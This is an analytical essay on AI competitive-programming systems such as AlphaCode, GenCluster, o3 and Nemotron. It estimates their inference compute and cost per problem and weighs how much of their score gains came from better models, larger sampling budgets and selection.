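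The best models of 2026 need less sampling to score well. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 396 points, 66% of those available, with a single sample. gpt-oss-120b scored 64 points fewer using GenCluster with 50 samples per subtask. GLM-5.2's samples averaged 86,000 tokens, more than twice the average for gpt-oss-120b under GenCluster, but it wrote far fewer tokens in total.

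### Feedback with the model held fixed

Deng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They tested gpt-oss-120b on the six problems of the 2026 IOI, keeping the model's weights fixed and allowing at most 50 submissions per problem. The gold threshold was 361.12.

| Source of feedback | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 240.49 |
| The judge, with ten programs per problem revised up to four times | 334.6 |
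| Arbiter, after one revision | 356.91 |
| Arbiter, after four revisions | 385.46 |

Getting feedback from the judge uses up submissions, but Arbiter reviews programs before they are submitted. gpt-oss-120b wrote 50 programs for each subtask or group of subtasks and revised those in which Arbiter found a fault. The system submitted only the final versions. Arbiter also explains the suspected fault, while the judge gives only a score. In a separate test on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, these explanations usually helped more than code for generating an input that breaks the program.

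A single round of revision added 116 points. GenCluster gained about as much on the 2025 problems by drawing 100 times as many samples from the same model, whereas one revision at most doubled the number of samples. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, and Arbiter also required its own training and computation for its reviews. Deng and colleagues did not equalize the computation used with Arbiter and with the judge, and the Arbiter system also started from more programs, so its 51-point lead does not prove that Arbiter's feedback is better than the judge's.

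### The live run at IOI 2026

Ficek and colleagues adapted the larger model for the 2026 IOI, and this version scored 535.4 points in its live run, 37 more than the best human. The problems were not yet public, which rules out the leakage that could affect scores on the 2025 set. IOI staff did not supervise the run, but the researchers say they kept to the contestants' time limit, submission limit and ban on internet access. They used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips and describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submissions, not equal resources.

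The researchers also accepted lower-quality samples so they could generate more of them, because GenCorrect needs large batches within a five-hour session. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision and having it predict several tokens at a time together made each chip generate tokens 3.7 times as fast, but cut the single-sample score on the 2025 problems from about 356 points to 317. They had retrained the model on solutions from GLM-5.2, which scored higher than their previous teacher and wrote shorter samples.

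The first four rounds followed the usual procedure, with 200 samples and ten submissions per problem. In the last round, the system drew 1,000 samples per problem and ranked them with a method borrowed from GenCluster. It ran every program on 100 generated inputs and scored the results with a script the model had written for each problem. In total, it drew 1,800 samples per problem, or 10,800 for the contest. Before the changes that made it faster, the model averaged 84,000 tokens per sample on the 2025 problems. At that rate, the full contest would use about 900 million tokens.

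After the contest, the researchers ran the standard procedure five times on the same problems, with 200 samples in every round. The runs averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0, three points below the best human's score, to 545.8. The live score falls within that range, so the live run's extra 800 samples per problem in the last round may have made no difference.

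## Compute per problem in a common unit

Counting arithmetic operations per problem accounts for differences in the number of samples, the tokens per sample and the arithmetic per token. AlphaCode generated a million samples per problem, about 31 times GenCluster's 32,500. But an AlphaCode sample had at most 768 tokens, while GenCluster's averaged about 37,000, so GenCluster generated more tokens per problem. Each AlphaCode token took about eight times as much arithmetic as a GenCluster token, so AlphaCode's maximum number of operations per problem was higher than GenCluster's.

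### Two operations per parameter

To generate a token, a language model multiplies each parameter it uses by a number computed from the text so far, and adds the result to a running total. Each parameter therefore takes about two floating-point operations, one multiplication and one addition:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

Active parameters are those a model uses for a given token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 116.8 billion total parameters for gpt-oss-120b, the model behind GenCluster, of which 5.13 billion are active. Most of the total is divided among 128 "experts" in each layer, and each token uses four of them per layer. Those experts account for about 3.6 billion of the active parameters, attention for about 1 billion, and the final step that produces the token for about 0.6 billion (the parts don't add up exactly because of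 rounding).

The formula omits the compute needed to read the problem statement, although a system can often do this once and reuse the result for many samples. It also omits attention, the comparison of each new token with earlier ones, which adds little for a short program but a lot for a long chain of thought. Finally, it omits running the programs. GenCluster ran up to 195,000 programs on 100 inputs each, or 19.5 million runs. Assuming one second per run, that would take about 5,400 hours on a single processor core.

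Two systems can also do the same number of operations at very different speeds. The change that made a small AlphaCode model 13 times faster worked because moving data in and out of memory had been the main bottleneck. More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in *Our latest work* that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

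### AlphaCode's million samples

With 41.1 billion parameters, AlphaCode's largest model needed about 82 billion operations per token. A million samples of up to 768 tokens each contain at most 768 million tokens, so generating them took at most 6.3 × 10^19 operations per problem.

This calculation treats every parameter as active for every token, which isn't quite right for AlphaCode. The encoder, which read the problem, had 8 layers, and the decoder, which wrote the program, had 56, so about an eighth of the parameters were not used for the generated tokens. However, the encoder had to read up to 1,536 tokens of problem statement, and the random tags made that text different from sample to sample. Counting the two parts separately raises the maximum slightly, to about 7 × 10^19.

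The real figure was probably lower, because most programs are shorter than 768 tokens. Li and colleagues report a median of 606 characters for the human solutions in their dataset. If AlphaCode's programs were about that long and tokens averaged two characters, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^19.

Li and colleagues also state that sampling and training required "hundreds of petaFLOPS days", without a breakdown. One petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so AlphaCode's maximum per problem is about 0.7 petaFLOPS-days. The researchers drew a million samples for each of the 117 validation problems from each of five model sizes. By the same formula, that took at most 112 petaFLOPS-days, including 85 for the largest model. Their other experiments needed more samples. This estimate roughly agrees with the reported total, but "hundreds" is too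 vague for a closer check. The reported total could also refer to the capacity of the chips they used, which is usually well above the number of operations the chips carry out.

### GenCluster's 195,000 samples

Samadi and colleagues used 7.3 billion tokens for sampling, or 1.2 billion per problem. At about 10 billion operations per token, sampling took 1.2 × 10^19 operations per problem. The ranking tournament doubled the total. The programs that generated and checked test inputs added little, since the model wrote 200 of them per subtask, compared with 5,000 solutions.

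| Per problem | AlphaCode, at most | GenCluster |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000,000 | 32,500 |
| Tokens per sample | 768 | 37,400 (average) |
| Tokens for sampling | 768 million | 1.2 billion |
| Active parameters | 41.1 billion | 5.13 billion |
| Operations for sampling | 6.3 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Operations including selection | About the same | 2.5 × 10^19 |

Attention adds substantially to GenCluster's total. Half of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers compare each new token with only the 128 most recent ones, but the other half compare it with all earlier tokens. Based on the layout in the model card, those full-attention layers need about 295,000 operations per earlier token for each new token. At about 35,000 tokens, attention therefore takes as many operations per new token as the active parameters do.

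For a sample of average length, attention adds 54% to the formula's result. The true addition across all samples must be higher, because attention operations grow with the square of a sample's length, so long samples raise the total more than short ones lower it. The addition can't exceed 172%, which it would reach only if every sample either stopped almost immediately or ran to the 120,000-token limit. GenCluster's sampling therefore took between 1.9 × 10^19 and 3.4 × 10^19 operations per problem, not counting the tournament. For AlphaCode, attention adds only about 3%.

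With these corrections, the estimates for the two systems overlap, so it's unclear which used more compute. Both probably used between 10^19 and 10^20 operations per problem.

AlphaCode solved about a third of its Codeforces validation problems, and GenCluster reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI. Nobody has published results for either system on the other's problems. IOI problems are generally harder, which makes GenCluster's result more impressive, but GenCluster also received partial credit and had 50 submissions, compared with AlphaCode's ten. The compute totals exclude training.

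### Why 1,024 samples do not fix o3's total

The length of o3's samples and its number of active parameters are unknown, so the table applies the formula to o3's 1,024 samples per IOI problem using three assumed lengths and two assumed parameter counts. Neither parameter count is an estimate of o3's.

| Tokens per sample | Tokens per problem | Operations with 20 billion active parameters | Operations with 200 billion |
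|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 4.1 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^18 |
| 30,000 | 31 million | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| 100,000 | 102 million | 4.1 × 10^18 | 4.1 × 10^19 |

The lowest estimate of o3's total compute is less than a hundredth of AlphaCode's maximum, and the highest is about two thirds of it. Counting attention over 100,000-token samples could push the highest estimate above AlphaCode's maximum. Even if OpenAI published o3's size, the total would still be uncertain by a factor of ten because of the range of sample lengths.

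*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI was evidently willing to spend a great deal on a single problem, but we can't infer from this what it spent at the IOI.

### What the GenCluster run would cost

Hosting companies offer gpt-oss-120b and charge by the token. GenCluster used 14.6 billion tokens in all, so each ten cents in the price per million tokens adds $1,460 to the bill. At an assumed price of 20 to 60 cents per million, the run would cost between $2,900 and $8,800, or roughly $500 to $1,500 per problem. The tournament accounts for half of that. The true bill could be lower, because hosting companies usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and the tournament uses many input tokens.

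A small share of the samples accounts for most of the score. Generating 50 samples per subtask instead of 5,000 would achieve about three quarters of the final score, while using about 73 million tokens and costing $15 to $44 at the same prices.

AlphaCode has no comparable price, because DeepMind never sold access to it.

### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They fitted a trend to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For a fixed score, the cost fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, they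 had too few models to be sure that the cost had fallen.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, later estimated a somewhat faster fall in price, averaging 13-fold per year on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, at about 75-fold per year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Companies may be able to charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

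Neither study covers competitive programming, but the 2025 IOI problems allow a rough comparison. GLM-5.2, the open model that outscored the 50-sample version of GenCluster with a single sample per problem, used about half a million tokens for the whole contest. Even at an assumed $10 per million tokens, far above the price range used for gpt-oss-120b, those tokens would cost about $5, roughly a third of the lowest estimate for GenCluster's 50 samples. However, GLM-5.2 came out after the contest, so its training data may include some of the problems.

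### Prices, compute and better models

A lower price for the same score can come from cheaper operations or from needing fewer of them. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which many companies can host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year and attributed the rest of the fall in open models' prices to better algorithms, including better training. Prices fell faster across all models than across open ones, and the difference is a rough measure of how much profit margins shrank.

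| Source of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Stronger competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three, multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

These figures are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the AIME total runs from about 5 to 26. The hardware assumption matters less. Using Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 would lower the figure for algorithms only slightly, to about 3.1.

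If the price of gpt-oss-120b halved, repeating the GenCluster run would cost half as much, but it would take the same number of operations and should earn about the same score. Cheaper hardware and stronger price competition lower prices in this way.

Compute fell, however, with NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model and GenCorrect. The model has 3 billion active parameters, so even if each of its 1,000 samples per problem had reached 255,000 tokens, the formula would give 1.5 × 10^18 operations per problem. That is about a sixteenth of GenCluster's total, and the model scored 21 points higher on the same problems. The saving doesn't depend on operations getting cheaper, but it did depend on extra training and the judge's feedback.

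The best models can become more expensive to run even as reaching any given score gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, setting the record costs ten times as much.

Comparing the rise in scores with and without an adjustment for cost gives an estimate of how much progress depended on higher spending. Among the most cost-effective models, the adjustment cut the rate of progress by about half on GPQA Diamond but by only about 15% on the mock AIME. Among the seven models that set GPQA records, it made no difference. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since costs and scores rose together over the period.

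## Dividing the gains between better generation and more spending

A newer system usually has both a better model and a different inference budget, so its lead over an older one can come from either. Separating the two causes requires testing the old and new models on the same problems, each with a small and a large budget. Developers rarely publish all four results.

### Four results and two orders

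Starting from the old model with the small budget, a developer can raise the budget first and then replace the model, or replace the model first. Both routes end at the same score, but they can divide the gain differently:

budget's part, if the budget rises first = old model, large budget − old model, small budget

budget's part, if the model improves first = new model, large budget − new model, small budget

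We can measure how many points a larger budget adds using either the old model or the new one, then attribute the rest of the gain to the better model. The two methods agree only if the larger budget adds as many points to the new model as to the old one. If the better model makes better use of extra samples, the extra points are attributed to whichever change is counted second.

Li and colleagues published all four results for a small version of AlphaCode, as part of an experiment that added improvements one at a time. They started with a plain 1-billion-parameter model, made five changes to its fine-tuning, and then added clustering. Every version filtered its samples on the public tests and submitted ten programs per problem. The model's size and the 768-token limit stayed the same, so the compute per sample stayed about the same too.

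| | 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples | Gain from more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 6.7% | 19.6% | 12.9 points |
| Improved model, with clustering | 12.2% | 28.4% | 16.2 points |
| Gain from the improvements | 5.5 points | 8.8 points | |

The total gain is 21.7 points. More samples account for 12.9 of those points (59%) if they are counted first and 16.2 (75%) if they are counted second. Neither order is more correct. The budget's average share across the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is 67%.

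The improved version includes clustering, which chooses among samples without changing how the model generates them. Before Li and colleagues added it, the improved model solved 12.4% of problems with 1,000 samples and 24.2% with a million. Clustering therefore lowered the solve rate by 0.2 percentage points with 1,000 samples and raised it by 4.2 points with a million. On average, 0.59% of this model's samples passed the public tests. At that rate, about six of 1,000 samples pass, and the system can submit them all. About 5,900 of a million pass, so the system has to choose which to submit.

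Without clustering, the changes to the model added 5.7 points at 1,000 samples and 4.6 at a million, a difference within the margin of error. Better fine-tuning and more samples therefore did not measurably reinforce each other, and the extra gain at the large budget came from selection.

How much a change helps can depend heavily on the sampling budget. Teaching the model to tell correct human solutions from incorrect ones added 3.8 points with 1,000 samples but only 0.8 with a million.

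The shares also depend on which budgets the table compares. If the small budget is 10,000 samples instead of 1,000, the two small-budget scores become 10.4% and 18.0%, and the share of the gain attributed to the larger budget falls to between 51% and 58%. It falls because the number of samples now increases a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two comparisons.

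The size of the improvement still depends on the sample budget when it is measured in samples instead of percentage points. By interpolation, the improved system with 1,000 samples did about as well as the plain model would have done with 24,000, a 24-fold saving. To match the plain model's score with a million samples, it needed about 18,000, a 55-fold saving.

Research on training compute has the same difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes improvements that give the same benefit at every training budget from those that give more as budgets grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that for the second kind, the measured rate of progress depends entirely on the older model chosen for comparison, and can appear to range from zero to unlimited.

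### What is missing from the later steps

The table applies the same test to four later steps. OpenAI's 2024 scores appear twice because o1-ioi is the older system in two comparisons.

| Step | Old model, small budget | Old model, large budget | New model, small budget | New model, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2, 77 Codeforces problems | **Missing** | 25% (1,000,000 samples) | 25% (100 samples) | 43% (1,000,000 samples) |
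| o1-ioi to o3, IOI 2024 | 156 (50 samples) | 213 (10,000 samples) | **Missing** | 395.64 (1,024 samples) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano before and after training, IOI 2025, all samples submitted | 130 (1 sample) | 272 (200 samples) | 291 (1 sample) | 461 (200 samples) |
| OpenAI at IOI 2024 and IOI 2025 | 156 (50 samples) | 213 (10,000 samples) | **Missing** | 533.29 (undisclosed budget, different problems) |

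The AlphaCode 2 comparison lacks AlphaCode's score with 100 samples on the same 77 problems. If that score were 5%, the total gain would be 38 points, and the larger budget would account for 20 of them if it were added before the change of model, or 18 if added after. The average of the two is half the total gain. It would be half whatever the missing score is, because AlphaCode with a million samples and AlphaCode 2 with 100 have the same solve rate. This budget counts only samples, so if each AlphaCode 2 sample took more compute, part of the half credited to the better model also came from using more compute.

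For o3, OpenAI would need to publish a score with 50 samples. The Codeforces results are closer to complete. o1-ioi was rated 1807 without selection and 2214 with it, while o3 was rated 2724 with ranking and would have been rated roughly 300 points lower with ten random samples. Of the 917 points between the lowest and highest ratings, the change of model accounts for about 510 to 620, and the larger pool with its selection for about 300 to 410. But o3's samples may contain much longer reasoning than o1-ioi's. OpenAI would have to limit o3's samples to the length of o1-ioi's to find out how much of the model's share came from longer reasoning.

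Ficek and colleagues published all four scores for their small Nemotron model. Of the 331-point gain, extra samples account for 142 or 170 points and training for 189 or 161, depending on which change is counted first, so each contributes about half. Every sample counts towards the score, so selection has no effect. The published results don't include the original model's average sample length. If training made the samples longer, some of the 161 to 189 points credited to training came from extra inference compute.

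The order of the training stages also matters. Reinforcement learning added 11 points after the model had learned from a stronger model's solutions, and about 19 when it came first. Nobody has tested GenCorrect, the procedure that later raised the score to 468.2, on the original model, so its contribution is known in only one order.

The gain from IOI 2024 to IOI 2025 is the hardest to divide between better generation and a larger inference budget, because OpenAI has not published a score for o1-ioi on the 2025 problems, a score for the 2025 system with a small budget, or the budget the 2025 system used.

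### The argument for better generation

Between 2022 and 2025, scores rose even as developers drew fewer samples and dropped much of the procedure surrounding the model. Those who credit better models for the gains argue that the models must therefore be writing better programs.

Scores clearly rose, even though the contests and scoring rules differed. The drop in sample counts is well documented through o3, after which OpenAI stopped publishing them. The drop has also not continued everywhere, as NVIDIA's live run at the 2026 IOI used 1,800 samples per problem, more than o3 did.

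Selection was simplified less than the trend suggests. OpenAI replaced o1-ioi's clustering with a simple rule for choosing o3's submissions at the IOI, but o3's Codeforces rating still relied on a learned scoring function. The model also does some of the checking itself while generating samples. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes o3's testing of programs against brute-force ones as a partial version of the strategy that people had designed for o1-ioi. This testing counts as generation because the model does it, although the same check would count as selection if a separate procedure ran it.

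Fewer samples do not necessarily mean less spending, though the argument also assumes they do. GenCluster drew about 3% as many samples per problem as AlphaCode's maximum, yet it generated more tokens, and the compute estimates for the two systems overlap. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for o3.

Proponents can avoid that assumption by comparing models at equal token counts. Zhang and colleagues did so for ByteDance's model, and the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead. The Nemotron scores support the same conclusion, because one sample from the trained model beat 200 from the original. During reinforcement learning, the trained model's samples were limited to about 255,000 tokens. If that limit also held in the test, the 200 original samples would have used fewer tokens in total only if they averaged under 1,300 each, which is implausibly short for a reasoning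 model working on olympiad problems.

### The argument for more spending

The opposing view is that longer reasoning is also inference spending. A model that writes 50,000 tokens before its program costs more to run than one that writes 500, and calling the result a better sample hides that extra cost. The highest published scores also used many samples. About 27 of the 73 Codeforces problems that o3 solved depended on ten attempts or on ranking a large pool of samples.

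A chart of scores against computation can't by itself show how much of the gain came from better generation. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that brute-force sampling also produces a nearly straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis, including on CodeContests. OpenAI's chart for o1 therefore provides little evidence that longer reasoning was more efficient than taking more samples. Ord guessed that longer reasoning was more efficient, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

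In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord split the improvement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's first reasoning models, into gains from training and gains from longer reasoning. He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He fitted a trend to the newer model's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate the score at the older model's length. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain from training, with output length held fixed. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

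| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

None of these benchmarks involves programming, and Ord notes that the analysis covers only one company's models. The straight trend line also exaggerates the result on the mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero. Longer reasoning still accounts for most of the gain if a curved line is used instead.

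Ord's calculation counts the gain from the better model first and the gain from the larger budget second. Reversing the order requires the older model's score with reasoning about 30 times as long, which nobody has published. Ord says reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use such long chains productively. If the older model would have gained nothing from them, the reversed calculation attributes all 34 points on MATH level 5 to training, instead of six. Training's share is probably between those figures, because the older model could have used the same tokens to generate 30 separate answers and take a majority vote.

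*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) had earlier attributed roughly half of the gain between the same two models to training and half to extended thinking. Epoch AI converted each score into the pre-training compute that would have produced it, and credited training with all of the newer model's improvement when extended thinking was switched off. But even in that mode, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord's method corrects for those extra tokens, which is one reason it attributes less of the gain to training.

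*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the gains from further training and further reasoning, using OpenAI's charts for o1 on the AIME. A hundred times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens.

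OpenAI reported that training compute and reasoning at inference each rose about tenfold for o3. If Ord's ratio held for programming, about a third of the combined gain over o1 would come from training and the rest from longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but questions the ratio because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, which have few data points. In a separate study at much smaller scales, one training method produced more than twice the slope of another, so newer methods may get more from the same compute.

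Epoch AI also objects that the extra cost is temporary. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold. Ord's comparison can't show such savings, because it follows one model to its highest score.

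Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different result from Ord's on the mock AIME. They estimated how fast scores rose over time, then added the cost of running the benchmark to the same regression:

logit(score) = a + b × time + c × log(cost)

The logit transformation accounts for the 100% limit on scores. If adding cost to the equation sharply reduces b, much of the progress coincided with higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that b fell by about half on GPQA Diamond but by much less on the mock AIME, where Ord attributes 92% of the gain to longer reasoning.

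Ord counts tokens for two models from one company, while the regression counts dollars across many models over 19 months. If a newer model writes ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price per token, Ord's method shows a tenfold increase in spending and the regression shows none. The regression also assumes that extra spending helps old and new models equally on the logit scale, so it gives a single answer where a table of four results might give two. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on the mock AIME benefited from reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise inference costs. Ord disputes the point about costs, arguing that the training improves results mainly through longer and more expensive answers.

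Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), argues that inference costs are rising for two reasons. Models now do larger tasks, which also take people longer, and they sometimes cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Greenblatt counts only the second as inference scaling and suspects that it explains little of the progress in 2025.

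Contest time limits make this distinction easier to apply. A default Codeforces round allows about 24 minutes per problem and the IOI about 100, so by this measure an IOI problem is roughly four times as large. GenCluster's compute per IOI problem was about the same as AlphaCode's per Codeforces problem, within the uncertainty of the estimates. GenCluster therefore probably used less compute relative to the time people get. IOI contestants have the same ten hours every year, so if OpenAI's 2025 system used more compute per problem than o1-ioi, nearly all of the increase was inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense.

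Greenblatt makes one exception for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he suspects that some of the main advances did come from using much more inference compute relative to human cost. This exception is relevant to OpenAI's 2025 IOI entry because its strongest model had just achieved one of those results.

### Selection as a third factor

Both arguments leave out selection, which can change the score without changing the model or its samples. GenCluster's results show how much selection matters, because the model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed the same throughout. The score for random choice from the smaller pool is an estimate, since pool size doesn't affect random picks.

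| IOI 2025 score, 50 submissions per problem | 50 samples per subtask | 5,000 samples per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 300 | 300.10 |
| Tournament | 332.27 | 446.75 |

The total gain is about 147 points. If the samples are added first, they contribute nothing and the tournament contributes all 147. If the tournament is added first, it contributes 32 and the samples contribute 115. The samples therefore account for either none of the gain or more than three quarters of it, depending on the order.

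Selecting among samples can also use up inference budget. Samadi and colleagues report that GenCluster's tournament used as many tokens as generating the samples, so an analysis that counts only the samples misses half of the tokens. Other kinds of selection take very little compute. For example, when o1-ioi was allowed to submit 10,000 programs, it could rely on the judge's tests to select among them.

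Fully dividing a gain among three factors takes eight results, one for each combination of the factors' old and new versions. Each factor's share can depend on the order in which the factors are changed, and there are six possible orders. No developer has published all eight results for any step between AlphaCode and the 2025 medal systems.

### Training compute as hidden spending

Better generation also takes compute, but developers use it before the contest. Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode's solve rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as long as the model's size suited the amount of training. The solve rate rose similarly with sampling compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore put more of it into training or more into sampling.

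OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more compute than o1, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which does not give either amount. Comparing the two models' samples therefore does not account for the difference in training compute.

Much of the modern training process consists of sampling. Ficek and colleagues first trained their model on 1.2 million solutions generated by a stronger model. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, they drew 1,024 samples per step and kept the model from step 39, after about 40,000 samples. Part of the search that AlphaCode repeated for every contest problem therefore happened during training, on other problems.

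Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as generation. Fine-tuning the model's 3 billion active parameters therefore took roughly 3.2 × 10^21 operations, if the 1.2 million solutions averaged 50,000 tokens (an assumed figure) and the model went through them three times. That is about 20 times the formula's total for GenCluster's entire run on the six IOI problems. The estimate leaves out attention, the stronger model's work in writing the solutions, and all earlier training.

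For a single contest, training the small model to reach gold took more compute than using GenCorrect, but over many uses the small model takes much less. If people gave the trained model 100,000 problems, the fine-tuning would add about 3.2 × 10^16 operations to each, or about 2% of the most that GenCorrect could have used per problem.

Ord makes the same point about commercial models. If a company increases its reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 10% of its pre-training compute, its total training compute rises by about 9%. Ord estimates that getting the same improvement from longer reasoning would require generating three times as many tokens for every answer. The advantage disappears as reinforcement learning grows. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

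### Claims that do not depend on the accounting

Models got better at writing programs even at a fixed inference budget. AlphaCode's fine-tuning changes raised its score at both 1,000 and a million samples, with almost no change in the compute per sample. One sample from the Nemotron model scored higher than 200 from its predecessor. These improvements took training compute, but they didn't come from using more inference compute per problem.

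Larger sampling budgets account for at least 59% of the percentage-point gain in AlphaCode's table and at least 43% of the gain in Nemotron's. Nemotron reached the gold threshold only with both better generation and a larger budget.

No published data support a single percentage split between better generation and more spending for the whole period from AlphaCode to the 2025 medals. The steps in that period were measured on different problems, and each lacks at least one of the results needed to calculate a split. Even a complete set of results can give two different splits.
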